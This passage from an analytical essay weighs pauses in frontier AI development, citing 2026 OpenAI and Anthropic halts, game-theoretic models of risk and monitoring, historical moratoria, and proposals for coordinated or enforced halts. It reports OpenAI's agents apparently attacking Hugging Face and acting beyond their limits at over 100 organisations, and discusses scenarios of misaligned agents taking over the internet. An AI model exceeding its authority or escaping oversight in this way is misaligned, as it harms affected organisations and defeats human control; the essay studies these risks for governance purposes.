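It is also unclear whether the August pause caused OpenAI to fall behind its competitors. On the day of Astra's release, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to Willison. Muse Spark 1.3 also scored higher than Astra. Four days later, Artificial Analysis revised the index, and Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place. Since a change in scoring can remove the gap, we can't use the index to measure how far two weeks of lost training set OpenAI back. The scores do suggest that OpenAI had several close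 competitors and no long lead when it paused.

### The size of effect to expect

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much OpenAI's two pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, could have reduced risk. If they had come at the start of Gan's takeoff period, stopped all capability research, and moved all the freed computing power to safety, a lab with a starting risk of 75 percent would have lowered it to about 70 percent. If customers had received the computing power instead, the risk would have fallen only to about 74 percent.

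The real pauses were partial, so even those few points look like an overestimate. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, but didn't publish how it divided the freed computing power in August. Gan's figures could also be too low, because Gan treats safety research as steady progress against every danger. Finding and fixing the one flaw that would have led to a catastrophe would reduce risk far more than 25 days of average research. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the repaired flaws was of that kind.

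Even if a pause reduced the risk by a few percentage points, two weeks without a catastrophe would not show it. Suppose the world faces a 1 percent monthly chance of catastrophe and a pause halves it (both figures are invented). The chance of two weeks without a catastrophe would then be 99.5 percent without a pause and 99.75 percent with one. These chances are so close that two quiet weeks are almost no evidence of whether the pause worked. The same is true of the quiet weeks after each restart.

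Comparing companies might reveal more, but a fair test would need two similar developers with similar failures, only one of which paused. No such pair existed in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both had failures and both paused. Meta, xAI and Google differed from them in their models, their use of agents and how closely they monitored those agents, so any difference in later incidents could have several explanations.

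Smaller incidents happen often enough to count. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after a review that began with the Hugging Face incident. Developers could publish how often such activity occurs for a given amount of agent work, before and after each halt. The raw number alone would be misleading, because better monitoring finds more incidents even when agents behave better. METR or another outside group could correct for this by running the same detection software over the logs from both periods. Nobody has established, however, how closely the frequency with which agents exceed their limits is related to the chance of a catastrophe.

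## Earlier cases of one side giving up a dangerous technology

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and their effect on competitors may not show for a year or more. Older halts are better documented, because archives and defectors have since revealed much of what the other side did. Four of them are the nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958, the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the pause in recombinant DNA research in 1974, and the pause in research on dangerous viruses from 2014 to 2017.

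### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to build biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to sicken or kill. The United States then destroyed its stockpiles while American and foreign reporters watched.

By contrast, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the very end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A few months later, the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. The secret programme violated the treaty from the day it took effect in 1975. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, and seven or eight of its plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year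 of being ordered to. It was by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

The American halt probably didn't drive the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme, so this case is weaker evidence against stopping alone than it seems. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the expansion mainly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed Soviet genetics for decades, leaving it far behind, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He thought the leadership would fund weapons more readily than medicines, so he warned that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make new pathogens. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the biological programme, backed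 him. The programme had been doing so badly before then that, according to one of its scientists, the military had considered closing it.

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons could have helped either side of the argument in Moscow over whether the Soviet Union needed them. Zilinskas thinks it may have encouraged the officers who saw no need for germ weapons when they had nuclear ones. Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had only moved the work to universities and private companies. The Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint had some merit, because a tour of one site cannot prove that nothing is happening at another.

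The United States also undermined its own halt. Since 1965, the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After November 1969, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

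The two leading historians of the Soviet programme have published somewhat different judgments of how much harm this did. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be right, since a government that has already decided to cheat might still make more anthrax if it believes its rival is doing so.

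It is similarly uncertain whether the renunciation produced the convention. Britain submitted a draft treaty in July 1969, and Nixon endorsed it when he announced his decision that November, although Leitenberg places the British proposal after the decision. Nixon's decision removed an obstacle to that treaty. The Soviet Union had opposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, but it changed its position in 1971, the year it approved the expansion of its own program. The convention had no inspections, so Moscow gave up very little by signing it.

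The United States, too, lost fairly little by giving up the weapons, because it kept its nuclear arsenal. American planners worried that poorer countries would acquire germ weapons as a substitute for atomic bombs. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* interprets the renunciation partly as a message that such weapons weren't worth having, which was misleading because secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. Criticism of American herbicide use in Vietnam was probably another motive.

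Western governments learned the full size of the Soviet bioweapons programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but this achieved little, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed.

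The total danger from biological weapons was probably higher in the 1980s than in 1969, but that does not mean the American halt raised it. If the United States had continued, the world would likely have had two large programmes instead of one, and the Soviet one would have had more to copy. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969. The halt cut off that source, but a good deal had already leaked or appeared in print, and civilian biologists in the West kept publishing the methods Ovchinnikov wanted.

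### The nuclear test moratorium

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally halting its nuclear tests. The United States and Britain continued theirs, but according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the announcement put Washington under great political pressure. People around the world feared radioactive fallout, and the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better bombs were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

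That summer, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to study whether secret tests could be detected. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two nuclear powers did the same. All three rushed through a last round of tests in September and October, which ended the Soviet Union's own halt after about six months. The joint moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

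The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1958 is the best historical example of a unilateral halt that prompted a rival to stop too, though each side could believe that stopping served its own interests. Eisenhower had talked about a moratorium as early as 1954. On 27 March 1958, just before the Soviet announcement, a panel of his science advisers reported that a ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly every size of weapon. State Department analysts thought Soviet leaders saw a ban as an easy way to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

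The three powers then spent more than three years arguing about inspections. The Americans wanted foreign teams to visit the site of any suspicious tremor, and the Soviets suspected them of wanting to spy. The United States hardened its position because new data suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The data were wrong because an Air Force office had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. By 1963 the Americans were considering as few as five or six inspections a year and the Soviets were offering two or three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

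The moratorium collapsed on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during the Berlin crisis. The United States followed with underground tests about two weeks later and resumed atmospheric tests the following spring. The two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet bomb of about fifty megatons. In the six years to 1958, the three powers had carried out 231 atmospheric tests. The later count also includes underground explosions, but the yearly rate was at least twice as high, so the moratorium had only postponed some tests.

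In the month the moratorium ended, President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister offered to ban only atmospheric tests, without any inspections. The Soviet Union refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. In August 1963, the Soviet Union signed a similar treaty that also banned tests underwater and in space. The three governments avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that was hard to detect.

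Restraint by one side is one of several explanations for the 1963 test ban treaty. In June 1963, Kennedy gave a speech promising that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. Burr and Montford credit the speech and secret letters between the leaders with breaking the deadlock. But they also write that the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and that the Soviet quarrel with China gave Khrushchev a reason to isolate Beijing. Other accounts put more weight on the two leaders' personal determination to avoid a war. The Soviet halt of 1958 brought experts to Geneva and the three powers into negotiations, but it's harder to credit it with a treaty signed five years later, after the moratorium had failed.

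The treaty also had a mixed effect on danger. Fallout from the superpowers' tests stopped. By one official American estimate, the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But underground testing became routine, and both countries kept improving their weapons. France had exploded its first bomb in 1960, during the moratorium. France and China did not sign the treaty, and together they carried out more than 70 atmospheric tests after it.

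### Recombinant DNA

In 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They were worried about accidentally creating a new disease. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they wanted to halt work with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. Other recombinant DNA research could continue.

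Every researcher complied with the recombinant DNA moratorium, though many protested, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories. But the field was only a few years old, as Katja Grace notes in her study of the episode, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result. About seven months after the appeal, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to restart. Those rules are still in force in the United States and have influenced regulations worldwide, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*.

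This was hardly a unilateral halt, since Berg's group asked everyone to stop at the same time and, as far as it could see, everyone did. The Soviet Union may have been a hidden exception. Its leadership had secretly made genetic engineering a military priority in 1971. Soviet weapons laboratories probably couldn't yet do much of what Berg's group feared, because most Soviet microbiologists didn't understand molecular biology. But according to Zilinskas, the programme later put genes for antibiotic resistance into plague bacteria, which is very close to what the appeal had asked everyone to avoid.

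Nobody knows how much danger the moratorium removed. The accidents that Berg's group feared didn't happen after work resumed, either because the rules worked or because the risk had been small all along. The halt gave scientists just enough time to write the rules before the technology became an industry. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech, which grew out of that method, opened in 1976.

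### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, so researchers can study how a pandemic might begin. After two laboratories made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, critics argued that an accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in this way. It asked researchers with existing grants or other funding to stop voluntarily.

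Of the four cases, this pause is the closest to one AI developer halting out of fear of its own work. The danger came from the experiments themselves, and there was no enemy to deter. The pause at first interrupted about twenty projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which later let many of them continue. It didn't bind other governments or private funders, and it produced no international agreement.

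Even among US-funded experiments, it was hard to decide which ones the pause covered. One NIH grant supported work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016, the NIH decided that the pause did not cover the planned experiments, on the condition that the team stop if a hybrid virus grew much better than its parent. Critics have disputed that decision ever since. A developer that announces a halt to "dangerous" training would also have trouble deciding which training counts, with the added problem that it would be judging its own work.

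The US government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of the riskiest proposals. If other laboratories did none of the interrupted work, the pause lowered the risk of an accident for three years, but there is no good count of how much they did. The dispute over funding this research continued, and in May 2025 the White House ordered agencies to suspend the funding again.

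### How the cases compare with AI

| | Biological weapons | Nuclear tests | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped first | United States | Soviet Union | American biologists | US government, as funder |
| What others did | Soviet Union expanded in secret | Joined after seven months, until 1961 | Joined, as far as anyone could see | Remained free to continue |
| Military value | Disputed on both sides | High | Little recognised in the open | Little |
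| Number of actors | Two main programmes | Three, then four | Many laboratories in a small field | Many laboratories and funders |
| Could outsiders see cheating? | No | Yes in the air, poorly underground | Only through publications | Only for American grants |
| What the halting side kept | Nuclear weapons | Existing warheads | Other DNA experiments | Other virus research |
| Total danger | Rose, probably for other reasons | Less fallout after 1963, little restraint on weapons | Unknown | Unknown |

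In all four cases, the side that stopped kept something that served much of the same purpose. A company that stops training but keeps selling its current models resembles the nuclear powers in 1958, which stopped testing but kept their warheads. A company that closes has no equivalent of Nixon's nuclear arsenal, so none of these cases is a precedent for a sacrifice that large.

Advanced AI combines some of the features in the table that are least favorable to restraint. Governments expect it to have great military value, as they did with nuclear weapons. Private companies are also building it for customers they could lose, whereas the 1974 moratorium came before there were any customers. More encouragingly, the number of leading AI developers is closer to the handful of nuclear powers than to the hundreds of laboratories that can work on viruses.

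Cheating on an AI halt would in one respect be easier to spot than a secret germ weapons plant, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres. But the Soviet germ weapons programme hid behind a civilian drug industry that used much of the same equipment, and a forbidden training run could be hidden in a similar way. From the outside, chips training a model look much like chips running one for customers. Whether inspectors could tell the difference matters only if rivals agree to inspections, since a developer that halts alone has no right to inspect anyone else's data centres.

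AI differs from these earlier technologies mainly in that it can speed up its own development. Anthrax and warheads can't help design better versions of themselves, so cheating gave a country an advantage only slowly. After fifteen years of illegal work at dozens of sites, the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still consisted of ordinary strains that hadn't been genetically modified, according to Leitenberg. Likewise, when the Soviet Union broke the test moratorium without warning, the United States resumed testing within weeks and suffered no permanent loss.

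The West took some seventeen years to discover the full extent of the Soviet violation and survived the delay. An AI developer might not get the same chance to recover. In Gan's model, a leader at full speed covers the second half of the distance to superhuman AI research in about three months, because each system helps build the next. If AI progress speeds up even half as sharply as Gan assumes, a rival that hid its work for half a year could get there before anyone noticed.

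## Halts agreed between rivals or forced on them

A developer that halts alone can only guess what its rivals are doing. An agreement assures it that others will stop too, and can give it the right to check. By the end of 2026, the leading American AI companies had agreed to give outside evaluators access but had not agreed to halt together. The American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks.

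### A pause that starts with a failed test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that all frontier developers pause whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous model. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
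3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the failed model, works out why it failed and adds protections.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The third step reduces the disadvantage of reporting a bad result, because rivals can't use the pause to get ahead. But a company that is behind might abuse it by triggering a pause to catch up, and a leader might do so to hold its competitors back. Alaga and Schuett suggest open testing methods and protection for whistleblowers as safeguards.

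Developers could follow the scheme voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, hire the same auditor, or obey a law. A contract is a weak commitment because a company can usually break it and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett thought that a shared auditor was the most promising option in the near term, and that governments should eventually require pausing by law.

Under the scheme, if the Hugging Face break-in had counted as a failed test, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would have stopped work on models similar to OpenAI's in July 2026. Instead, they learned in mid-August that OpenAI had already finished a two-week pause. But Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause and which other models count as similar. A company with a major release coming up would have a strong reason to decide that its model was different.

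They also thought China was unlikely to catch up during a pause, because pauses would be short, American export controls limited China's access to chips, and Chinese companies were wary of how their government would react to language models. The last reason is weaker now, since by June 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software vulnerabilities that had led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5.

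### Antitrust law and the cartel objection

Competitors who agree to stop training also agree to hold back a product, which may violate antitrust law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent the verified joint pause Anthropic had raised that June.

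Companies could reduce the legal risk by making separate commitments without discussing them. An auditor could also tell each company about a failed test, so that they wouldn't have to contact each other. These arrangements make a joint halt harder to organise, because each company has to commit without knowing what the others will do.

Some critics think an antitrust exemption for AI companies would be harmful. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that coordinated pacing would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers, which would find regulation harder to bear.

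Labs would probably benefit from a joint slowdown, but the safety case for it could still be right. In Gan's market model, a common rule more than triples each lab's expected payoff, mostly by lowering the risk of catastrophe. The model has no prices, so it can't show how much customers would lose if labs used a pause to charge more.

A government could avoid much of the antitrust problem by imposing the pause itself. A mandatory pause would also cover companies that refuse to join a voluntary one.

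### From the pacing letter to the White House accord

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask for a pause. They wanted an international effort because, they said, every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) adds that the tools would have to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

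OpenAI supported the effort. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. By September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seemed to think that point was close. Axios quotes him as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

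That same month, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, but he thought an extra year or two would now be very useful. AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

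Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing didn't mean halting training. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals.

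Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right."

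President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the warning about commercial incentives but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Global Times and Karpf both objected to a leader setting the speed for everyone else. Their objection is a good reason to have someone else set it, but doesn't show that a limit would fail to reduce risk.

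On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Gan's model, each lab therefore still gains as much by speeding up, so the accord doesn't slow the race.

The audits could also reduce risk by getting labs to use more of their computing power for safety. In Gan's model, if all three labs had to raise that share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent even if they kept racing. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent. The accord requires neither measure, so its effect on risk depends on how much its auditors can persuade companies to change.

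Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. A firm with that much revenue at stake may hesitate to recommend a long halt. Even an independent evaluator couldn't start a joint pause under the accord, because no signatory has to stop when another company's model fails a test.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that competent and moderately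 cautious companies can make the risks very small. If they can't, a slower race may only postpone the catastrophe.

In Gan's model, labs would also slow down without any limit on speed if every lab published its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead by working faster, and each would bear all the danger its research created, so they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real labs, however, publish late and keep some findings private. Full publication would also help foreign rivals, so it makes more sense as part of an international agreement than as a substitute for one.

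### What a mutual pause adds

Gan's two-country model shows how much a pause could reduce the risk if both countries kept to it. Each country stops improving its AI but continues safety research, so the trailing country stays behind.

If the first country to finish ends the danger from both (first-arrival closure), a twelve-month mutual pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a twelve-month halt by the leader alone lowers it to 29 percent. The follower's participation lowers the risk by only two more points because the leader does the same extra safety research and finishes first in both cases.

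The larger benefit is that two countries pausing together can stop for longer, whereas a leader pausing alone has to restart after twelve months or lose its lead. A 24-month pause leaves a risk of 7 percent, and a 36-month pause leaves 2.3 percent. If a full-speed takeoff would last 36 months instead of 18, the risk after a 24-month pause is 26 percent.

A mutual pause reduces risk much less if each country's programme stays dangerous until it is complete (independent closure). Even a 24-month pause then leaves a 79 percent risk, compared with 99 percent if both race. After the pause, the follower still has to pass through the most dangerous levels with its weaker safety research. An agreement that stops capability research without improving the follower's safety work therefore leaves most of the danger.

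### Why an agreement weakens with time

Gan's agreement game adds inspections to his prisoner's dilemma. A country that secretly races while the other halts still gets 3.2 if nobody catches it in time, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. If the other country finds out soon enough to restart, both fall back to the 1.0 of a mutual race. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth

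3.2 − 2.2p

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if p is 32 percent or more. Monitoring of this quality turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game.

The amount of monitoring this takes depends on how long a secret programme would need to reach the halted leader. At the start of the pause, the follower would need twelve months. For a 32 percent chance of detecting the programme within that time, inspectors must make a finding about once every 31 months on average. In the example, this monitoring costs each country 0.86, less than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

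Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. With computing power doubling every six months, each has 16 times as much after two years. In the model, this makes research four times as fast at the same level of capability. A country that starts cheating at that point will catch up faster than if it had cheated from the start, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

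| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Monitoring cost to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the two countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

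In the model, the agreement can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but the two countries never agree if it costs twice as much. The employees who signed the pacing letter were asking for tools that could lower this cost, and in the model it matters a great deal whether governments have them before they negotiate. Slow responses also shorten the agreement, which lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a violation.

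Safety research can also prolong the agreement. In Gan's simulation, requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking that it does, cuts the risk under a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. If the countries' own estimate of the risk under cooperation falls by the same proportion, from 10 to 6.8 percent, the value of honest cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6 and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The follower's better safety record would also matter when its programme resumes.

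The agreement is more fragile if the follower depends less on copying the leader. Gan assumes that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, which is probably too high for China. At 61 percent, the agreement lasts 8 months, and at 41 percent it lasts 2.5 months. If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, no agreement is possible unless monitoring is cheaper.

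These dates assume that overtaking a halted leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but if the leader waits for the scheduled restart, it still finishes first, in month 39.6. If governments care only who finishes first, the follower has much less reason to cheat. But they probably also care who is ahead before anyone finishes, because a more capable system could already have military uses.

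The agreement works only if governments fear a race enough to pay for inspections but are still willing to restart one if the other side cheats. The game assumes that they see a 10 percent risk of catastrophe under cooperation and a 40 percent risk in a race. If they instead believed the model's own figures of 2.3 and 80 percent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay halted than restart the race. The follower would know this, so inspections wouldn't deter it until six months of safety research had made a race less deadly. The agreement would then work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If governments saw only a 28 percent risk in a race, cooperation would be worth so little to them that the agreement would lose its appeal almost immediately.

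### Plan A and MIRI's agreement

The AI Futures Project's Plan A involves a much longer pause. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They develop AI slowly until 2035, pause when it reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited facilities. The two countries also make their research transparent to each other.

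Five years is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, and longer than the 31.8 months with cheaper monitoring. But the example includes no limit on the number of chips. If the two countries froze their computing power at the start of a pause and did no research that made it more productive, the catch-up time would stay at twelve months and the cost of monitoring wouldn't rise. Counting chips would then help enforce the freeze as well as reveal cheating. A freeze would be expensive, though, because the same chips serve customers.

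Pausing at the level of top experts would also mean keeping very dangerous systems for five years. Gan's equations give such systems a state hazard of about 0.6 a month if developers raced to that level in 18 months. Keeping them for five years would then make a catastrophe almost certain, even with ordinary safety research during the pause. If developers had instead taken six years to get there, with safety research at its usual rate, the hazard would be about 0.006 a month and the five-year pause would carry about a 6 percent risk in one country. This rough calculation leaves out the danger during those six years, but it suggests that the slow years before 2035 may matter at least as much as the pause.

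The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes stopping much earlier. Its draft agreement, led by the United States and China and open to other countries, would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. That is about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing AI systems considered safe, so some state hazard would remain.

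MIRI's draft would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. An international technical body would track chips and check how their owners used them, with help from national intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. The agreement would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. The research ban addresses a weakness of limits on training runs, since better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power. But banning research is more intrusive than counting chips, and inspectors can't detect research that scientists do in their heads.

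MIRI sets no restart date. The halt would last, possibly for decades, until developers could continue without risking extinction or the other catastrophes the agreement is meant to prevent. Plan A's fixed date lets both governments plan ahead, but the safety work might not be finished by 2040. MIRI's condition avoids a premature restart, though each government might suspect the other of using it to prolong the halt for its own advantage.

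### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments are far from either agreement. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither announcement limited training or gave either side a right to inspect the other's data centres. The next exchange was due by November. In his essay, Amodei welcomed the reporting channel and the White House's support for further cooperation.

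The hotline could still be useful. If an AI agent escaped and attacked systems in the other country, a quick report might stop that government from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. Regular contact might also help officials judge whether the other side fears losing control of AI, which each side needs to know in a trust game. The two governments' public positions suggest little common ground so far.

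Export controls make a broader agreement harder to negotiate. Amodei wants the United States to keep them while it pursues coordination with China. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, which gives inspectors slightly longer to detect cheating. But China has less reason to sign an agreement that would keep it behind and leave the controls in place. Relaxing the controls in return for inspections might make an agreement more attractive to China but also speed up its secret programmes.

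### Stopping a rival by sabotage

A country can also try to halt a rival's AI project without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state could start by spying, move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his coauthors think this threat already exists, because a large AI project is much easier to damage than to protect.

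The threat of sabotage reduces what a country can expect to gain by racing alone. Gan's payoff for racing alone is 3.2. If successful sabotage would reduce that to 1.0, the country would prefer a mutual halt when it thought sabotage had at least a 32 percent chance of succeeding. The calculation is the same as for inspections, but here the rival relies on spies and weapons instead of a right to inspect and restart.

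Spies may not be able to tell when to act. Even if they could tell training from ordinary customer use, the decisive advance might be a new algorithm instead of a larger data center. Hendrycks and his coauthors reply that AI companies have many employees and poor security, so foreign intelligence agencies can learn a lot about their work. They also suggest inspections by AI systems that could check for violations without revealing trade secrets.

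That may be enough to find a large project, but judging how dangerous it is will be harder. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company didn't establish until 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face of 11 to 13 July. A foreign agency would usually know less than the developer. It would also raise false alarms. As an invented example, suppose one in twenty large projects is dangerous, and an agency correctly classifies 90 percent of both the dangerous and the harmless ones. Only about a third of its alarms would be correct, so a state that acted on every alarm would mostly sabotage harmless projects.

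The other major danger is war. A country might treat an attack on its most valuable data centres as an attack on the country itself, especially if people died. Sabotage also no longer works once the rival has a system powerful enough to defend itself. A government that thinks this point is near may strike on weak evidence, and its rival may hurry to finish the system first.

Hendrycks and his coauthors propose that states make the sequence of possible responses clear in advance and build data centres far from cities. States could also begin with sabotage that kills nobody. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, offers some precedent, because it destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges without starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it soon replaced the centrifuges. Covert sabotage also won't deter a developer that mistakes it for an ordinary fault and repairs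 the damage.

Even successful sabotage may reduce the risk only briefly. It can stop a training run, but copies of the model may survive elsewhere, and the rival may rebuild in secret with less attention to safety. An attack could also disable the monitoring that keeps a misaligned system contained. A state would have to repeat the attack whenever the project recovered, and each attack would risk war.

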